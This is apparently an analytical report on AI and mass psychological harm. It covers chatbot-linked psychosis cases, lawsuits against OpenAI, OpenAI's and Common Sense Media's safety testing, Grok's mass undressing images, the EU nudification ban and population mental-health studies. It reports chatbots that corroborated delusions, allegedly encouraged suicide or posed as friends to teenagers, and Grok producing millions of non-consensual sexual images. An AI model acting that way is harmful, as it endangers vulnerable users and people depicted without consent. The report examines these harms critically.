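Detailed case reports show how hard it is to separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a collection of published cases, includes a 26-year-old woman who became psychotic while trying to "digitally resurrect" a dead sibling through a chatbot. She had a 36-hour sleep deficit and had recently started taking stimulants again. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause, but thought it had affected the patient's behaviour and willingness to accept treatment. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who already had psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot.

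Sceptics point out that people with psychosis have long believed that radio and television were sending them messages. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* places chatbots in this tradition, but acknowledges the important difference that chatbots reply. A chatbot can therefore agree with a user who believes that his parents are plotting against him. The cases make it plausible that chatbots aggravate or prolong some delusions. It is much less certain whether they also cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

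### Lawsuits

By February 2026, a California court had combined several mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

More lawsuits followed during the year. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in the United States, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to kill herself (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). A Californian with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents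 plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The complaints are allegations from one side. Court cases may still produce better evidence than surveys, because each side can demand documents from the other, including records of conversations. But a court decides whether a company is responsible for what happened to a particular person. Even if the families won many cases, the rulings would not show how many other users ChatGPT had harmed, or how many it had talked out of suicide.

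### How OpenAI tests its models for these harms

OpenAI changed ChatGPT without waiting for proof that it caused harm. With help from more than 170 clinicians, its staff wrote guides to good and bad replies for each subject, retrained the model and tested it on conversations chosen because a bad reply was especially likely. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model of 15 August 2025 with the update of 3 October. The percentages below are the share of replies that met the company's standards in automated tests, which used more than 1,000 conversations on each subject. The last column gives the clinicians' assessment of the new model compared with the older GPT-4o.

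| Subject | August model | October model | Bad replies, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer than GPT-4o |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer than GPT-4o |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer than GPT-4o |

In the August results, the model that was ChatGPT's default for seven weeks failed almost three quarters of the hardest tests on psychosis and mania. Its everyday failure rate would have been far lower, because ordinary conversations are much easier than these tests. But OpenAI released the model before the tests were part of its standard checks, so it discovered the weakness when people were already using it.

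The improvement is probably real but smaller than the automated scores suggest. OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly shows that the model had learned the company's rules. The clinicians saw a more modest gain, although their comparison was with a different model. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71–77% of cases, and two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A score of 97% therefore means that the model follows OpenAI's guides on questions where experts often disagree about the right answer.

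A model's safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. In Morrin's collection, people had typically used the chatbot for a year. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In February 2026, it said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. All these tests grade the model's replies and don't measure whether users became less ill, which would require following the users.

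### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings and filters for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17. It includes study tools, reminders to take breaks and limits on sensitive content. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about dangerous conversations. OpenAI also promised that ChatGPT would not suggest to teenagers that it had feelings.

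Seven weeks later Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology, called the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. The group's researchers had tested ChatGPT with the same prompts before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 in total, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. They found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm. But it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the researchers thought it should have, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person.

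The group set a pass mark of 95% for five severe harms that it calls Red Lines, and ChatGPT fell below it on three. OpenAI has committed to act on the thresholds in its own framework, but not on these limits.

OpenAI rejected the findings, telling Axios that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice (Fried 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The main dispute is over alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. They did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of such conversations, and concluded that the system depends more on a teenager's history than on how serious the teenager's messages are. OpenAI said that linking accounts can take several hours and that much of the testing took place before the linking was complete.

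Both explanations fit the results, because an account with weeks of history has also had time to finish linking. Common Sense Media could find out which is right by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the test. If OpenAI is right, the alerts work better than the report suggests, but a parent who links an account during a crisis could still go several hours without a warning.

The testers also registered accounts as adults and repeatedly told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version. OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate someone's age, and that it gives users some extra protection in the meantime.

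Neither organisation is neutral. OpenAI is defending its own product, and Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). If anything, that funding makes Common Sense Media's harsh verdict more credible. OpenAI says its data show that ChatGPT gave crisis hotline details to under-18s more often during the test period. That could mean ChatGPT was missing fewer teenagers in crisis, or that more teenagers were in crisis. We can't tell which unless OpenAI publishes how many ChatGPT missed.

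## Could AI-made harassment and traumatic content harm people on a mass scale?

Chatbots can harm their users, but people can also use AI to hurt someone who has never used a chatbot. Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, already have a very large number of victims, some of whom suffer badly. The idea that a fabricated emergency could traumatise millions is much more speculative. Past scares suggest that one would frighten many people for a few days but make far fewer ill.

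### Deepfakes and sextortion

Image-based sexual abuse means taking, making or sharing intimate images of someone without their consent, or threatening to share them (sextortion). *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports that 22.6% of more than 16,000 adults surveyed in ten countries in mid-2023 had experienced at least one of these. Most victims said the abuser was a current or former partner. Much of this abuse needs no AI, because a partner may already have real pictures.

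Estimates for deepfakes alone vary widely. The table adds figures from earlier surveys, collected by Umbach and colleagues and by Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) in *There is nothing fake about the harm*.

| Who answered | Type of abuse | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in ten countries | Any image-based sexual abuse | 22.6% |
| Adults, several studies | Threats to share images | 6.8–18.7% |
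| Adults, one earlier study | Sexual deepfakes | 1.2% |
| Adults, other studies | Sexual deepfakes | 1.8–14.1% |
| 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Sexual deepfakes | 6% |
| Young people aged 13–17 | Sexual images made with AI | 36.3% |

The researchers asked different groups different questions, and many surveys don't separate deepfakes from other image abuse, according to *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research. But even the lowest figure, 1.2%, would mean 600,000 victims in a country with 50 million adults. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) cites a study in which at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year.

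The effect on victims varies too. In one study that Umbach and colleagues describe, 61% of 957 victims of image abuse reported negative feelings, such as humiliation or fear, about their most significant experience, and the other 39% felt neutral or positive. In another, women whose intimate images had been shared were more than twice as likely as other women to show depression or anxiety. The abuse may not explain all of that difference, since a violent relationship could lead to both the abuse and the depression.

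These studies cover image abuse in general. Flynn and colleagues focused on sexual deepfakes, interviewing 15 victims and 10 perpetrators in Australia. The victims described anxiety, depression and shame much like those of people whose real pictures had leaked. They also worried that others would believe the fakes, and felt they had to prove them false. Victims whose abusers had only threatened to make or share a picture stayed anxious that it might happen. Fifteen interviews can't show how common severe harm is, but they are evidence that fake pictures can do real damage. Fakes also make extortion easier, because the extortionist no longer needs to obtain a real picture.

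### The Grok images

On 29 December 2025, users of X gained a feature for altering real photographs with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Many asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. In nine days it posted more than 4.4 million images, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

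The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made a separate estimate for an 11-day period. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million and used AI to help classify them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It judged 12,995 to be sexualised, which gives

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million.

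This total includes men and children. The nonprofit's figure for women was almost 2 million, close to the newspaper's. The nonprofit also estimated that Grok made 23,000 sexualised images of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That estimate is rougher because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample.

All of these figures count images. They don't show how many different people appeared in the images, how many had consented or how many became unwell, so nobody can calculate the psychological harm from them.

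X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January, according to Newswav. By then, victims and regulators around the world had protested. Grok's separate app reportedly continued digitally undressing people after X added the restrictions.

Websites and apps that undress people in photographs already existed, so Grok probably added little technical ability. But now anyone on a large social network could do this to a stranger's picture, at first without paying, and post the result publicly. A capability threshold would be a poor way to catch this, because far weaker models can make the same images. A simple propensity test would have worked better. Before launch, a tester could have asked Grok to undress someone in a photograph and seen whether it agreed.

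### Europe's ban on nudification

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The EU added two prohibitions to Article 5, which already banned some manipulative systems (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

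Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse-detection tools, against this material. The ban resembles a frontier framework in that the company needs its protections in place before it sells the product. But the ban sets no minimum number of victims and does not require proof that a victim became ill.

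Legislators could write such a rule because the forbidden output is fairly easy to recognise. A harassment campaign made up of individually harmless messages is harder to define.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU just after its ban on AI nudification began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It is too early to judge enforcement, but the ban will probably work better against large companies with business in Europe than against anonymous websites.

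### What AI adds to harassment

AI has greatly reduced the money and skill needed to make sexual fakes. Earlier methods usually needed several pictures, specialist software and a lot of practice. Flynn and colleagues quote an estimate that someone can now make a 60-second pornographic video from one clear photograph in about 25 minutes, for free. The perpetrators they interviewed felt anonymous and unlikely to face consequences.

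Language models could make written abuse easier to produce in the same way. A harasser who controls a thousand automated accounts could have each one send a different message that mentions the victim's job or family, and reply whenever the victim does. Cloned voices and faces could make impersonation more convincing. The surveys above covered images, so they don't show how often people use AI for written abuse or impersonation.

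AI doesn't change why people abuse each other. A stranger using it still wouldn't know, as an ex-partner would, which relatives or colleagues the victim most wants to keep from seeing a picture. Social networks can still delete posts and close accounts, whichever model produced the abuse.

Harassment could reach a mass scale in two ways. Thousands of people could each abuse someone, as Grok's users did, or one group could automate the abuse of thousands. Frontier frameworks focus on a single capable attacker, so they suit the second case better, but there is far more evidence for the first.

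### Watching violence on a screen

People can also suffer from violence they see only in the media. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014), in *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*, surveyed 4,675 American adults, including 846 in Boston and 941 in New York, two to four weeks after the 2013 attack. They asked how many hours a day, across all media, each person had spent on coverage of the bombings in the week after they happened. They also scored symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge, on a scale from 30 to 180, and the average was 43.

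People who took in six or more hours of bombing coverage a day scored 15.6 points higher on acute stress than those who took in less than an hour and a half, after adjustment for earlier mental health and other differences. They also had more than nine times the odds of high acute stress, with a wide plausible range of about 4 to 24 times. Direct exposure to the bombing added only 5.7 points to the acute stress score.

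The comparison cannot show that watching the attack was worse than being there, because only about 53 participants had been at or near the site. Most of the people the researchers counted as directly exposed had not been there but were close to someone who had. High acute stress was also uncommon, at 4.5% of the whole sample, and the researchers did not treat it as a diagnosis.

The main objection is that distress may lead people to seek out more coverage. Holman and colleagues think distress and viewing most likely increase each other. Adjusting for people's earlier television habits barely changed the result, but this doesn't rule out that the people most upset on the day then watched the most.

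*Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress* (Thompson, Jones and colleagues, 2019) followed 4,165 of these people for three years, until after the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. People who had seen more coverage of the Boston bombing had more symptoms six months later (a correlation of 0.33), and those with more symptoms then watched more coverage of the Orlando shooting (0.29). This fits a cycle in which coverage and distress increase each other, though another trait, such as a generally anxious temperament, could produce both correlations.

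Across 43 studies with 31,162 participants, the average correlation between watching television coverage of disasters or attacks and post-traumatic stress was 0.17, as Pfefferbaum, Nitiema and Newman (2019), in *Is Viewing Mass Trauma Television Coverage Associated With Trauma Reactions*, calculated. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in symptoms that viewing could account for:

0.17² ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

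That is small for an individual, but it could still mean many extra cases in a large population if viewing causes the symptoms.

The evidence is mixed. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* found that Boston residents reported less distress in periods with more coverage of the marathon, although this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. What people see matters as well as how much. Holman, Garfin and Silver's 2024 review of the field, *It matters what you see*, written ten years after their first Boston paper, reports that people who had often seen bloody images had more symptoms six months after the bombing, even after adjustment for their total hours of coverage. This is relevant to fabricated footage because its makers can choose how bloody it is.

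### Content moderators

Content moderators, who review posts that may break a platform's rules, see violent and sexual material because their job requires it, so they are less likely than television viewers to be looking at it because they are already upset. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. Of these, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 34.6% in earlier research that relied on an anonymous online sample. Moderators who encountered distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points worse, on a scale from 0 to 40, than those who encountered it weekly or monthly.

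The relationship between exposure and distress suggests that exposure may cause distress, but the survey relied on moderators to report how often they saw content they found distressing. Someone who was already struggling might find more of it distressing. The survey also had no comparison group in other jobs. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

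RNZ (2024) reports a much higher figure from Kenya, where an assessor judged that 81% of 144 moderators had severe post-traumatic stress disorder. They had volunteered for assessment from among 185 people in a legal claim about the work, so they are unlikely to represent moderators in general. He said the content they saw daily included murders, suicides and the sexual abuse of children. Few social media users would see nearly as much of this content, even during a large hoax.

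### A false missile alert

A false alarm is the closest real event to a fabricated emergency, because in both cases people react to a message about something that isn't happening. On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill." An employee had sent it by mistake during an exercise. The authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

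Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver studied 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who were probably in Hawaii, from six weeks before the false missile alert until 18 days after it. *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert* (Warren, 2019) reports that the share of tweets with anxious words rose from about 3% to 8% on the day of the alert and took about two days to settle. Among people who had not used such words beforehand, it took 41 hours to settle and remained higher than before the alert. Among those who had been moderately anxious beforehand, it took 23 hours. A small group who had been very anxious beforehand used fewer anxious words afterwards, perhaps because the scare had made their other worries seem smaller.

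The timing leaves little doubt that the alert caused the increase. It is less clear how much people suffered, because Twitter users are not typical of the population and their words are an imperfect guide to their feelings. Tweets also can't show whether anyone developed a lasting illness.

The correction did not reassure everyone at once, and some people didn't know whether to believe it, according to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*. University of Georgia researchers found that most people tried to check the original warning on social media or with news outlets, according to Science Focus' *Missile threat?*

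### Could someone fake an emergency?

Suppose someone floods social media with fake footage of an attack on a large city, adds false emergency alerts, and reaches 20 million people before the authorities can deny it. Producing the footage would be the easiest part. The Grok case shows that one AI product can make millions of realistic images in days, and that a social network can publish them before anyone intervenes.

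The false alert in Hawaii is good evidence that a false warning can frighten many people. But it came from the state through an official system, and a video from an unknown account would have much less authority. A hoaxer who wanted to repeat it would need access to the official system but no help with the wording, since anyone can write a convincing alert in a few words. Helping someone break into that system would be a cybersecurity danger, which most frontier frameworks already cover.

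The weakest step in the argument for mass harm is the claim that such content would cause lasting illness. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, 17% of a national sample of Americans outside New York City reported symptoms of acute stress, and 6% still had high levels of post-traumatic symptoms six months later, according to the 2024 review by Holman and colleagues. Those attacks were real and people had good reason to fear more, so a hoax that the authorities expose within hours would probably do much less damage. In one small experiment, people rated gory pictures less negatively if they believed the pictures were fake, though women rated real and fake ones about the same. Exposing a hoax may therefore help some viewers more than others.

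Hoaxers also don't need a frontier model. During the war between Israel and Hamas, people shared graphic images with false descriptions, and these can frighten viewers because the violence is real. Under a test of marginal risk, such as OpenAI's "net new" criterion, another convincing video adds little risk.

A frontier model might make a scare much worse by prolonging the deception. People in Hawaii tried to check the warning, and a hoaxer with a capable model could prepare for that by inventing eyewitnesses, local news reports and official statements that all agreed, then revising them as the authorities issued denials. That could keep people afraid for days, and some might stop trusting genuine warnings. This is plausible, but it is conjecture, since neither the Hawaii research nor the studies of news coverage tested a deception that was revised to counter corrections.

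## What happened to mental health when whole populations were exposed to a harm?

Terrorist attacks, the covid-19 pandemic and social media have each affected millions of people at once, so they offer some guide to what AI could do to a population's mental health. Most New Yorkers who developed post-traumatic stress after September 11, 2001 recovered within six months, though many of those closest to the attacks did not. The pandemic made the average person only slightly more depressed, but across the whole world that may have added tens of millions of cases of depression. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, more than twenty years after Facebook began.

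### New York after September 11

Galea, Vlahov and colleagues (2003), in *Trends of Probable Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in New York City*, called random telephone numbers to survey adults about one, four and six months after the September 11 attacks. They asked about symptoms in the previous 30 days, such as nightmares about the attacks. They call the disorder "probable" because they used a questionnaire rather than a clinician's diagnosis.

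| Time after the attacks | Probable disorder, Manhattan south of 110th Street | Milder symptoms, same area | Probable disorder, whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.5% | 17.4% | Not surveyed |
| 4 months | 1.7% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 6 months | 0.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% |

The researchers interviewed different people in each survey, so they could not track anyone's recovery. But the last survey also asked about the whole period since the attacks. About 7.4% of New Yorkers had probably had the disorder at some point in that period, and only a fifth of those still had it, so most of the fall was probably real recovery. The milder symptoms did not fall any further after four months.

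Even 1.5% of the city's adults was about 91,000 people, while the attacks killed about 2,800. Roughly a third of those still ill had not been directly affected, meaning they had not been hurt, joined the rescue, or lost a friend, a relative, a job or property. An attack can evidently make many more people ill than it kills, although most of them recover.

The risk varied widely between people. Among those with four or more earlier traumas, 15.1% developed the probable disorder, compared with 2.5% of those with none. Of the people who developed it, 40% of those who had lost a job because of the attacks were still ill at six months, compared with 14% of the others. The six-month figures come from only 159 people, but it makes sense that people recover more slowly when part of the cause is still there.

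### The people who did not recover

A random survey of a large city will include very few people who were inside the World Trade Center towers. Galea and colleagues' last survey had ten. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder among Survivors* (Hamwey, Gargano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on people who had been in or near the towers but were not rescue workers, much of it based on a health registry they could join. Two to three years after the attacks, 13–19% of the residents, office workers and passers-by in the registry had post-traumatic stress disorder. The rates were about three percentage points higher at the next survey, in 2006–2007. In 2015–2016, they were still 12–16% among those with no diagnosis from before the attacks.

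People who felt unwell may have been more likely to join the registry, so these rates could be too high. That wouldn't explain why the rates stayed high for so long.

Rescue and recovery workers have fared similarly. *A 20-year longitudinal cohort study of post-traumatic stress disorder* (2025) covers 12,822 of them. For those with the disorder, symptoms took a median of 8.9 years to improve, and about 10% of responders still reported elevated symptoms after two decades.

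Researchers have found much the same pattern after other kinds of trauma. *Trajectories of resilience and dysfunction following potential trauma* (2018), a review of 54 studies, gives these averages: 66% of people were resilient, 21% became ill and recovered, 11% stayed ill and 9% became ill only later. (The figures add up to more than 100% because not every study found all four patterns.)

The city-wide figures are a better guide than the registry's for estimating the harm from an AI-made scare, because a hoax would not expose anyone to a building collapse.

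### Depression and anxiety during the pandemic

In the best-known estimate for the pandemic, Santomauro, Mantilla Herrera and colleagues calculated that it added 53.2 million cases of major depression in 2020, an increase of 27.6%, and 76.2 million cases of anxiety disorders, an increase of 25.6% (*Global prevalence and burden of depressive and anxiety disorders*, *The Lancet*, 2021).

The researchers estimated the number of cases rather than counting them, using 48 studies that had measured depression or anxiety in the same population before and during the pandemic. They modelled how the changes related to infection rates and reduced movement, then used that relationship to predict the change in 204 countries and territories. Most of the studies came from western Europe and North America, so the figures for poorer countries are largely predictions. Only three studies used diagnostic instruments;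 the others used screening questionnaires.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2023) reached a much less alarming conclusion in *Comparison of mental health symptoms before and during the covid-19 pandemic*. They reviewed 137 studies, nearly all of which had questioned the same people before and during the pandemic. In the general population, depression worsened by 0.12 standard deviations, which they describe as minimal. The changes in anxiety (0.05) and general mental health (0.11) were not statistically significant.

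The two results look contradictory, but they may describe nearly the same change. Santomauro and colleagues estimated that major depression rose from 2.47% of the world's population to 3.15%. On a normal curve, 2.47% of people lie more than 1.97 standard deviations above the average, and 3.15% lie more than 1.86 above it. To get from one to the other, the whole curve would have to move by

1.97 − 1.86 = 0.11 standard deviations.

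Sun and colleagues found almost exactly that for depression. Their plausible range ran from 0.01 to 0.24, so some of the agreement may be luck. Still, "a quarter more cases" and "minimal worsening" can both fairly describe the same year.

*A hidden pandemic?*, which combines earlier reviews, reports larger effects of 0.20 standard deviations for depression and 0.29 for anxiety. There is less evidence on how long the effects lasted. According to *COVID-19 and common mental health symptoms in the early phase*, depression was still raised between May and July 2020. Sun and colleagues found only three groups that researchers had surveyed again later in the pandemic, and symptoms in those groups had stayed the same or improved.

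Some groups did much worse than the average. Women's symptoms worsened by about 0.2 standard deviations on all three of Sun and colleagues' measures, and parents' general mental health worsened by 0.39. Santomauro and colleagues estimated that young people were affected more than old people. But depression also rose among older people in England, from an average of 16% in earlier years to 26% in 2020, according to *Immediate and Longer-Term Changes in the Mental Health and Well-being*. People who already had a mental illness, whom a safety team might well have expected to be vulnerable, improved slightly, though those studies included only 457 people.

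The cause of the extra illness is also unclear. Infection, lockdowns, closed schools and lost income all came together, and Santomauro and colleagues did not try to separate their effects. They point out that economic shocks alone can have large effects. In Greece, the share of people with major depression rose from 3.3% in 2008 to 8.2% in 2011, during the financial crisis. Unlike the post-traumatic stress in New York, that harm was still growing after three years, probably because the hardship continued. Everyday use of a chatbot would also be a continuing exposure, so the quick recovery after September 11 is not much reassurance.

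### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, realised that this gradual spread had created something like an experiment, because a long-running survey was already asking students about their mental health. In its simplest form, their method is:

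effect = (change at colleges that had just got Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges still without it).

The subtraction removes anything that affected all students alike, such as a recession. The researchers found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health, and that more students said poor mental health was harming their academic work. Depression rose by 9% and generalised anxiety disorder by 12% (Todesco, 2022, *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*). These are relative increases, so if 20 students in 100 had been depressed before, about 22 would be afterwards. The researchers think the most likely reason is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

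The research on Facebook's arrival at colleges is some of the best evidence that social media can harm a population, but it has two weaknesses. The method works only if students at the different colleges would otherwise have changed in the same way, and the first colleges to get Facebook were not typical. Facebook has also changed since then. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) notes that the early site had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The US Surgeon General's advisory on social media and young people nonetheless cited the research.

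AI companies usually release a new model to everyone at about the same time, so researchers rarely get a comparison like this for chatbots.

### Paid breaks and the dispute about teenagers

Researchers have also tested the effects of social media by paying people to leave it. In 2018 the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid randomly selected American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election, which Allcott and others published in 2025, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04.

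Random assignment makes these results more reliable than survey findings, but they come from adults who left for a few weeks while their friends stayed. A teenager who leaves alone may miss invitations and gain less as a result than if the whole class had left. The experiments also can't show what years of use do to someone who started at eleven.

The most disputed case is teenagers' use of social media and smartphones. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt think it is a major cause of the rise in depression among young people since the early 2010s, especially among girls. But in 2019 two other psychologists, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing.

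Researchers disagree partly about what to measure. Orben and Przybylski's figure covers many kinds of screen use, including television, and Haidt and Twenge argue that it hides a stronger link between heavy social media use and depression in girls. Their critics reply that girls may spend more time online because they are depressed. Even with better surveys, comparing users with non-users will understate the effect if social media has changed how all teenagers spend their time, because non-users are then affected too. But a rise in depression that coincides with the spread of smartphones could have other causes. Braghieri and colleagues, who did find harm, still describe the ultimate causes of young people's worsening mental health as largely unknown.

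### Australia's age limit

A new Australian law might have helped to settle the matter. Since 10 December 2025, the largest social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, but so far most children have stayed on them.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study led by Australia's University of Newcastle, which surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the ban took effect and again three months after. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. About 15–19% of the adolescents had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's. Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

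Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, got similar results. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often in March as before the ban, and that their parents knew less about it. The regulator blamed the companies' weak age checks. Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026) reports that eSafety found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. This is only weak evidence that children won't switch from social media to chatbots, because few of them had left social media.

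These results cover only use. The law has barely changed how much time children spend on social media, so we can't yet tell from it whether spending less would improve their mental health. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes other Australian research suggesting that the age at which children start, their parents and their schools may matter as much as restricting access. But parents who make their children wait probably differ from other parents in many ways, so something besides the later start may be protecting their children.

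### Why a small shift can matter

In the 1980s the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 in 1,000 births, but they were so numerous that they had about half of all the babies with the condition. Mothers aged 40 and over had a far higher risk but only 13% of the affected babies.

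Rose also explained why researchers can miss the cause of a common disease. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, comparing the sick with the healthy would lead them to conclude that lung cancer was genetic, because people would differ only in their susceptibility. To find the cause, they would need to compare whole populations or look at changes over time. As daily chatbot use spreads, researchers who study only users will have the same difficulty. They may learn which users are vulnerable, but not whether chatbots are making everyone's mental health slightly worse.

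Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, that their scores for depression follow a normal curve, and that 5% lie above the cut-off for a probable disorder. That cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If the chatbot makes every user worse by an amount s, the new share above the cut-off is

1 − Φ(1.645 − s),

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. For a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the later deactivation experiments, the share rises from 5% to 5.54%:

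0.0054 × 1,200,000,000 ≈ 6.4 million people.

If the chatbot instead severely harmed only a million especially vulnerable people, raising their rate of illness from 5% to 50%, it would add 450,000 cases. The slight shift adds fourteen times as many, though no individual user would notice it.

### How far to trust the 6.4 million

The figure assumes, first, that the chatbot affects everyone equally, which the pandemic did not. Suppose a tenth of users get worse by 0.5 standard deviations and the rest do not change. The average shift is still 0.05, but the number of extra cases rises to about 9.1 million. The number of cases could also fall while the average got worse, if the chatbot slightly depressed cheerful people and helped those close to the cut-off. The average shift alone is therefore not enough to calculate how many people become ill.

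The choice of cut-off matters just as much. Sun and colleagues warn that most questionnaires have cut-offs designed for screening, which deliberately pick out many more people than have a disorder. The same shift of 0.05 gives very different totals depending on where the line is:

| Share above the cut-off before | Share after | Extra people among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.4 million |
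| 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.4 million |
| 15.9% | 17.1% | 14.9 million |

In every row, the people who cross the cut-off were already very close to it and got worse by only 0.05 standard deviations. Calling them 6.4 million new patients makes the change sound much bigger than it was for any of them. More people will also score above the cut-off if they become more willing to admit to feeling low, even if nobody feels any worse.

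It is also unclear whether the effect is real. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, far more than the chatbot trials have had so far. The effect could also be beneficial, as it was with the wellbeing app that slightly reduced loneliness. If a chatbot improved everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations, the same formula would give about 6 million fewer cases. A company would need to know the direction of the effect before it could use this kind of estimate to justify holding back a model.

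Finally, the effect has to last. If only a fifth of the new cases remained after six months, as with post-traumatic stress in New York, 6.4 million would become about 1.3 million. But New Yorkers were recovering from an event that had ended, whereas people who use a chatbot every day might not recover until they stopped using it or the company changed the model.

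## Can psychological harm be measured on the same scale as deaths and damage?

Health researchers measure depression and death in the same unit, so simple arithmetic can convert a threshold in deaths into one for illness. The equivalent rise in illness is too small for any realistic experiment to detect. A chatbot could therefore exceed a framework's threshold without anyone being able to show it, and a false accusation that it had would be just as hard to disprove.

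### Converting deaths into depression

The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which represents one lost year of healthy life. The Global Burden of Disease project, which compares hundreds of illnesses and injuries, used it in *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026). In simplified form,

DALYs = (deaths × years of life lost per death) + (years of illness × disability weight).

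The disability weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, which is equivalent to death.

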